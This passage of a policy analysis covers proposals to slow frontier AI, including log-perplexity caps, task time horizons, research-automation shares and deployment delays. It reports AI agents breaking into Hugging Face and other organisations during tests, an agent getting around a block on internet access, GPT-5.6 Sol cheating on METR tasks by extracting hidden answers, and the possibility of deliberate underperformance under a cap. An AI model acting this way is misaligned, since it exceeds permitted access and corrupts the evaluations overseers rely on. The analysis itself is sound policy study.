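None of the outcomes announced by early December limits training compute. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the United States and China to address security risks together, but he did not propose a cap either.

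The American and Chinese governments each have reasons to avoid a cap. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, so an equal limit would take away an American advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. China suspects that a slowdown would lock in that lead. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap with American models and adding electricity supply faster than the United States, so it would be accepting a cap just as its position improves. When Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its progress, he also asked for tighter export controls, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed his appeal as fearmongering.

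Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Congress elected in November to be more willing to regulate AI, but overriding Trump's veto would take 67 votes in the Senate. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest developing verification technology now, though they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Starting now would be useful because several of the checks are years from being ready.

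Wiblin also thinks stronger export controls would help the United States negotiate a treaty if it ever wanted one. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. Bessent believed China was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to count most new chips at a handful of factories outside the country, and a register will depend much more on access to Chinese factories.

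## AI capability: proposed limits on prediction error and automated research

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year as methods improve. Regulators could avoid part of this increase by limiting what the training produces. By late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers were discussing two kinds of measure that might define such a limit: how well a model predicts text, and how much AI contributes to AI research.

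### The pacing debate of 2026

Supporters of a slowdown call it "pacing". AI company employees published a letter in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too.

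OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their own work, mostly because of security failures. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

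Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also opposed one. President Trump said the United States would not slow down, and the Chinese government dismissed Amodei's appeal.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private pact to delay better products could look like one even if its purpose was safety. A limit set by Congress would avoid this problem.

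### What log-perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their base models by log-perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to hold conversations and solve problems. Log-perplexity is a model's average prediction error per token on text that was not in its training data, so a lower score is better.

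Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the test text, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct token and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average is the log-perplexity:

L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 1.386 and 0.916, and their average is 0.775. Reversing the logarithm gives e^(−0.775) ≈ 0.46, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 46%.

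OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. The table shows the scores Pachocki discussed, the abilities he linked to them, and the typical probability, calculated the same way.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
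| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Expected | Unknown, but probably transformative |

### Pachocki's case for a limit

Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better pretraining, so a limit on log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, would apply even to abilities that nobody has thought to test. He expects this measure to stay informative after models solve nearly everything in existing benchmarks. The measure also works the same way however much of the research AI does, which matters to him because he thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

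He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before they exceed it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He does not propose a value for the first limit. He expects new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 window, and he wants shared rules for testing models in that window by the time anyone first uses them.

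The link between scores and abilities is weaker than it may appear from the table. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so the correlation does not show that a lower score caused the results in mathematics. Expecting something important to happen near 0.70 is an extrapolation.

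Pachocki himself names four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not measure progress made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable.

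The share of avoidable error that a given drop in score removes depends on the lowest possible score, which is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.50, and 55% if it is 0.65.

The score misses some progress, which is a bigger problem for a limit. According to thezvi, OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The models became far more useful in that time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates that GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, and GPT-5 could complete ones that take a person about three hours. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

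Log-perplexity still has advantages over compute as a quantity to limit. As training methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same compute, so a compute cap becomes looser, but a log-perplexity cap does not. Thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers log-perplexity for this reason. A developer can also measure log-perplexity repeatedly during training and stop before reaching the limit, whereas biologists learn how an altered virus behaves only after they have made it.

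### Why equal models can get different scores

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes. Two companies' models could give the same 1,000 bytes of text exactly the same probability and still have different log-perplexities if their tokenizers cut the text into different numbers of tokens.

| | Company A | Company B |
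|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Total error, the sum of the negative logarithms | 200 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity | 200/250 = 0.80 | 200/200 = 1.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

The two models predict equally well, but a rule against scores below 0.90 would ban only company A's. Company A could then comply by switching to longer tokens, without making its model less capable.

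Bits per byte corrects this by dividing the total error by the length of the text, which is the same for everybody:

bits per byte = (L × tokens)/(bytes × ln 2)

For company A this is (0.80 × 250)/(1,000 × 0.693) = 0.289, and for company B it is (1.00 × 200)/(1,000 × 0.693), which is also 0.289. (Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits.)

Microsoft, which uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, has published a score that needs no such correction. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, announced that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had permission to report the result, but Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other companies may need to use bits per byte and different test texts.

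A shared text would not remove every difference, because a company that trains on more computer code will predict code better. A limit measured only on code would therefore restrict a company that specialised in software more than one that specialised in biology. A mixture of texts would reduce this bias, but the companies would have to agree on the mixture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of training methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on question-answering tests because prediction error on one fixed text would not have compared them fairly. They found that better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold.

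Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, but noted that Anthropic may be unable to do so until 14 December because of a legal quiet period following its stock market listing in November.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's scores

METR, the American non-profit behind the estimates Lee cites, tests AI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post on its blog, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the faster rate, there is less time to agree on a limit before models reach it.

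| Step | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| From 0.76 to 0.68 | 3.6 years | 6.2 months |

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar view from public information. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The company could then apply computing power it had not been able to use well. Gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks Cotra and colleagues should have treated it as the default explanation and calls their main chart clickbait.

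The earlier scores give this explanation some support because progress was already uneven. The score fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for almost three years. The step to 0.70 could take longer than 4.6 months if 2026 was another burst and progress slows again, or less if AI's own contributions become more important. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

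The break could also be partly a measurement error. Thezvi reports that OpenAI admits its test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. An error of 0.01 in a score equals about three weeks of progress at the new rate and five and a half months at the old one. But the fitted line has fallen by more than 0.1 since February, so random errors of 0.01 could not have created the break. A bias shared by the newer scores could have.

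Thezvi also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test text into fewer tokens, the models after GPT-4 would have looked worse than they were. That might explain some of the slow progress after 2023, but the change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no model with a lower score for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

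One of their concerns is cheating, because a developer who wants to stay above a limit on prediction error has to make its model predict worse, which is much easier than making it predict better. In their example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so the error on every Z is infinite. The average error is then infinite too, even though the model may be extremely capable.

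A less obvious version would also work. The developer of a model that scores 0.70 could make it give the correct token a probability of one in a million in 0.5% of cases. Each of those tokens would then have an error of 13.8. The average would rise by 0.005 × (13.8 − 0.7), or about 0.066, so the model would score 0.766 and meet a minimum error of 0.75.

An auditor might notice that a few tokens account for nearly a tenth of the total error. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and briefly train the model themselves to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company may have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps.

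Another concern is overhang, the progress that builds up unused during a pause. Suppose a limit holds models at 0.76 for six months while researchers keep finding improvements at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. If companies could apply all of them at once when the limit ended, they could move to about 0.68 and pass through Pachocki's window in one step. A company could also break the limit early, or somebody could steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues reply that even a temporary delay provides extra time, and that regulators could relax the limit gradually.

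Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better systems despite the cap. This is a serious objection to relying on log-perplexity alone, since OpenAI's models improved a lot after 2023 with little help from pretraining. They regard the objection as a reason to add other limits. They are less worried about comparing different companies' models, because they think a third party could easily make a shared test text, but they point out that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

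They discuss three other ways to slow AI:

- **Limits on algorithmic progress** would restrict research into better pretraining methods as well as the training runs that use them.
- **Compute reallocation**, which Dean and Larsen propose, would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable.
- **Deployment lags** would make developers wait before using a new model.

Overhangs also arise when a company could move computing back to capability research or start using models it had held back. Limits on algorithmic progress would reduce the overhang from unused methods, and Larsen and colleagues would support a log-perplexity limit much more strongly if it included such limits. But inspectors would find it hard to check what researchers think of and try out in small experiments.

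### Task time horizons

A limit could instead depend on what finished models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks of different lengths and estimates where their success rate crosses 50%. An outside group that can run a model can therefore measure its horizon without seeing how the developer trained it.

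Lee lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, as they did on METR's original chart, that range covers about 15 months of progress. The margin was wide because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks.

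Models can also cheat on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did when METR (2026) tested it, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the test result depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. Under a cap, a developer would instead have an incentive to lower its model's score by making it fail hard tasks. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make deliberate failure harder to detect.

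*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest capability update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. The models were weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models take longer to saturate tasks like these, but people have to grade the answers and may disagree.

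Benchmark horizons may also overstate how much AI can do in real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that evidence, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is closer to two hours than twelve. Naam's case that horizons are shorter is persuasive, but the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, from 23%. A regulator would therefore have to specify which tasks to use when measuring horizons against a limit.

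### The share of research that AI leads

Many supporters of pacing worry that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can supervise it. Measures of research automation relate more closely to this danger. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders could check such a figure only with access to its internal records.

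The share of tasks led by AI depends on how people divide the work. Suppose a company records 1,000 tasks and AI leads 260 of them, or 26%. If managers merge those 260 into 130 larger tasks, AI leads 130 of 870, or 15%. If they instead split each of the 260 in two, AI leads 520 of 1,260, or 41%. The company could meet a limit of 20% by merging tasks, without changing what anyone did. Weighting tasks by the hours a person would need prevents this, but someone has to estimate those hours.

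A given increase in AI's share of research work speeds research up more when that share is already high. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. A limit near the top of the scale would therefore have to be very precise. Progress is also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

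The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed thresholds for automated research. Companies would have to supply most of the evidence on whether they had crossed a threshold, and an inspector would need their records to verify it. A company close to the threshold could put a person nominally in charge of work that AI does, so the definition of "automated" would matter as much as the level at which the threshold is set.

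Other measures are easier to collect but less informative about research. In a review of the evidence, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code it merged, while staff at the company estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold. METR recommends caution with such self-reports because more code does not necessarily mean more research. OpenAI tracks its researchers' use of AI agents, which reached a median of $2,400 a day in October at public prices. An auditor could check this figure against usage logs, but it would change whenever prices did.

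OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publish these indicators. Reporting rules would let outsiders track them over time, even if there were no agreed limit yet.

### Measuring acceleration

Companies have also defined thresholds by the resulting speedup in AI progress. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, one way for a model to reach the most serious level for self-improvement is to cut the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate before anyone could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold.

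A test over a shorter period would be less reliable. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 12 points a year and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two measurements then has a standard error of 2.8 points. After three months, normal progress would add 3 points and doubled progress would add 6, a gap too small to distinguish from measurement error. After a year, they would add 12 and 24 points, and the acceleration would be obvious.

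Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September to assess whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research dramatically or would now do so. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

METR then studied Anthropic in much more depth from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company gave METR data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

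Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, according to a quotation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the faster improvement of Anthropic's models in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents at the time. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, which could be the same advance arriving later.

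This is a reasonable objection to using the public scores alone. METR also had internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful from the published report, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to companies as well as states, because evidence that would convince outsiders may also help rivals. METR also warned that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, and that the index, which uses tasks that are easy to check, might exaggerate the improvement.

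The choice of models also changes the result. METR estimated 1.9 times from Anthropic's index, compared with 1.7 in an earlier company document that left out the newest unreleased models. An inspector who saw only public models would therefore learn about an acceleration late.

### Delays counted in days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay setting out limits that do not depend on measuring capability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

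To check the length of a delay, an inspector has to know when the count starts. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin in January. The delay is probably real, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could confirm later dates if they can see the training logs.

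The 14-day wait would probably slow research very little. Suppose a company produces a new model every 90 days, and the new model makes research 2.0 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 1.8 times for the old one. In 90 days with the new model, the company would do as much research as it could in 180 days without AI. Using the old model for the first 14 days reduces that by 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days, or 1.6%. With a 90-day wait, the company would always be one model behind and would lose 10%. The wait also gives evaluators time to test a model before it helps to build the next one. However, Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, and decides for itself which work qualifies.
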